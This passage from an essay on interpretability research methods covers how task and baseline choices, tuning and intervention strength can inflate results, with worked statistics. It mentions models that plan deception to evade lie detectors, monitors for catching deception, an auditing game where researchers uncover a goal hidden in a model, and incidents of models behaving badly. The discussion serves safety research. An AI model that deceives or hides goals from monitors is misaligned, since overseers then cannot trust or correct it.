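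Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further in this direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on the long-term goal of understanding networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Another is that the company needs to explain incidents in which its models behaved badly.

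Nanda and colleagues are also wary of findings from toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 small, because the findings may be quirks that don't occur in the most capable models. This is a problem for the cost estimates above, because the checks are cheapest on the models whose results are least likely to carry over. A multiverse analysis of a frontier model could cost thousands of times more.

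### Choosing the task and the baseline

Practical tests have their own researcher degrees of freedom, because researchers have to choose the task, the score and the method to compare against. Nanda and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks. For example, a lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that openly write "I should lie now", but miss a model that plans its deception carefully.

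They are more relaxed about when researchers choose the task. In exploratory projects, they accept a proxy task that a researcher picks after seeing the results, as long as the method achieves something real on it. This lets a researcher try several tasks and report only one that favors the method. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, so on any task it is equally likely to score higher or lower. A researcher who tries five independent tasks has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, chance of finding at least one where the new method scores higher. Requiring a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level would lower this to 23%, which is still far too high if readers hear about only one task.

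The effort put into the baseline matters just as much. Suppose a researcher scores two methods on 200 items, and both have a true accuracy of 80%. Each score then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the researcher tries 50 settings of the new method, reports the best score on those same items, and runs the baseline once, the new method will appear about 6 points better on average if the scores are independent, and less if they are correlated. Testing on fresh data would remove this advantage. But if tuning really improves accuracy, a method that was tuned would still have an advantage over a baseline that wasn't.

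Interventions add further choices. Anthropic's figure of 8% depends on which vector the researchers subtracted and how strongly. A stronger intervention might reveal more of the model's usual behaviour, or it might disrupt the model and cause bad behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Reporting the rate at several strengths, alongside the effect of random vectors of the same length, would help distinguish these possibilities. A multiverse analysis of the intervention would include the same checks.

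A different criticism is that practical tests select for research that beats a baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods involve overhead that methods based only on a model's outputs avoid, yet have to beat them on the same score. For instance, a system that puts activations into words may describe thoughts the model never had, and a high average score on a monitoring task would not show which descriptions were false.

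Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can derive a surprising prediction from their explanation and see whether it comes true. This works, but it makes the practical test very similar to a confirmatory experiment, so readers again need to know how many predictions the researchers tried and whether they chose the successful one afterwards.

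Some practical tests avoid most of these problems by having different people set the task and attempt it. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues recommend as an example to follow, one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model, and other groups tried to discover it without being told what it was. The investigators were free to explore however they liked because they could not adjust the task to suit their method. The first group's work takes the most effort, and a team can be tested on each hidden goal only once.

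Testing on real behaviour is harder because the behaviour may be rare. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of some kind of deception. The monitor would have to catch all of 29 known cases, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the deception occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the company would have to search about 290,000 conversations to find that many cases, without relying on the monitor. Creating artificial cases takes much less work, but then the result depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

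Answers to some of the most urgent questions cannot be scored. Lindsey writes that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation influenced it. Investigators can run a practical test of a feature's influence by changing that part of the situation and rerunning the model many times. To work out what the model was "thinking", they may have only the record of one event and no known correct answer to compare with. They can still repeat the analysis with other layers, probes and settings to see whether the conclusion changes, and report every version they tried.
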